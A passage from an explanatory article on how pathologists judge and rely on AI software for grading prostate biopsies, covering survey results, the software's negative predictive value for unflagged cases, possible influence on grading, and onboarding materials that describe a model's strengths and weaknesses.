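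The answers about grading are less contradictory than they look. Agreement in 51% of cancers still counts as "most", and the figure would have been higher if the researchers had combined Grade Groups 4 and 5. They also measured agreement partway through the study but surveyed the pathologists at the end. Browning and colleagues suggest that the pathologists' confidence in the software's grading grew as they used it. If so, the survey cannot show whether that confidence came from seeing the software proved right or from getting used to it.

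### Confidence in a case without a flag

The eight respondents ranked support for a benign diagnosis when the software flagged nothing as its most useful function, followed by support for a cancer diagnosis. All eight agreed that a biopsy without a flag would usually be benign or at most PIN (abnormal cells still confined to existing glands), and that the software did not generally miss suspicious areas.

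In the second-read phase, the software's negative predictive value was only 77% at one hospital and 83% at the other. It flagged nothing in 54 cases, and most of its misses in those cases were atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), not cancer.

| Final diagnosis | Cases | No flag from the software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 293 | 2 (0.7%) |
| ASAP | 28 | 9 (32%) |
| Benign or PIN | 65 | 43 (66%) |

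The pathologists' confidence was therefore well founded for cancer but not for ASAP. The software has no separate category for ASAP, and pathologists disagree about when to use the label. At hospital A, they used it for 9.2% of cases in the second-read phase and 3.9% in the concurrent phase. If only missed cancers counted as errors, 52 of the 54 unflagged cases (96%) would have been correctly cleared.

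The predictive value was also low because only 17% of the cases were benign. If half had been benign, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a value of about 95%.

Pathologists are least able to judge from experience whether a missing flag is correct. When the software wrongly flags benign tissue, they see the mistake when they look at the spot, but they learn that it missed a lesion only if they find the lesion themselves. A pathologist who searches unflagged biopsies less carefully will find fewer of these misses, and may trust the software more as a result.

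### Whether the software sways them

Browning and colleagues also asked whether respondents were concerned that the AI might influence their grading. Three agreed, three disagreed and two were neutral. The researchers point out that the overall pattern of grades did not change significantly after the software was introduced. This is some evidence against a general shift towards higher or lower grades, but the AI could still have influenced individual patients' grades, because changes in opposite directions would largely cancel out.

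Asking about particular decisions might produce more useful answers. Bulten and colleagues had their readers state after every biopsy whether the AI had influenced the grade. Comparing those statements with the grades that changed would show how well pathologists notice such influence, but the paper does not report that comparison.

People's accounts of their habits have a similar weakness. The CONFIDENT-B pathologists said they normally checked every mark, yet one of them overlooked a partly outlined micrometastasis. Exceptions like this are hard to remember, but they matter more for patient safety than the usual habit does.

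A pathologist's account can correct a misleading measurement. In Articulate Pro, the software seemed to have found a tiny cancer that a pathologist had missed, but the pathologist explained that they had already noticed the area. Browning and colleagues also interviewed and observed the pathologists at hospital A. They published preliminary findings in 2024 and are preparing a fuller account.

### What pathologists want to know first

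For *Hello AI* (2019), a Google team interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions for prostate biopsies. As well as an explanation of each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know beforehand what the model was good and bad at, what its designers had optimised it for, and what its "point of view" was. They compared this to knowing a colleague whom they ask for a second opinion. If a colleague tends to grade high, for example, a pathologist can allow for that.

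*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team turned these wishes into training material. The pathologists wanted to know who had labelled the training slides, whether the model could see the patient's history, and how it handled difficult material such as crushed tissue. At first, the team could not answer the last question because its labels recorded the grade but not features such as crushed tissue.

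Standard accuracy figures did not help the pathologists much, because they did not know how their own accuracy compared. They found it more useful to know whether they or the model was more likely to be wrong when the two disagreed. The team had found that general pathologists tended to grade some Group 1 cancers as Group 2, and that the model was better at telling the two groups apart. The team therefore told the pathologists to consider the model's suggestion carefully when they were unsure between the two groups and the model chose Group 1.

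The material also warned about mistakes no pathologist would make, such as marking half of a gland as cancer and the other half as benign. Some users later said the warnings made such errors less startling.

Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues used this material in their Google grading experiment. Seventeen of the 20 pathologists completed the feedback afterwards. Only nine of them mentioned the rule about Groups 1 and 2, although all had received a weekly reminder.

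| Pathologists | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 who mentioned the rule | 71% | 78% |
| 8 who did not | 69% | 72% |

The nine who mentioned the rule were significantly more accurate than the others with the AI but about equally accurate without it, so they were probably not just better at grading. Cai and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the feedback and caution that it does not prove cause and effect. The pathologists who remembered the rule may have paid more attention to the AI in general, or may have remembered the rule because it had helped them.

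Meyer and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling participants about an algorithm's accuracy and workings did not change their grading. The results may differ because a pathologist can act on a rule for one specific disagreement more easily than on an overall accuracy figure. To test this, researchers could randomly give some pathologists the rule and others only the accuracy figures, then compare how often each group accepts the model's advice when it is right and when it is wrong.
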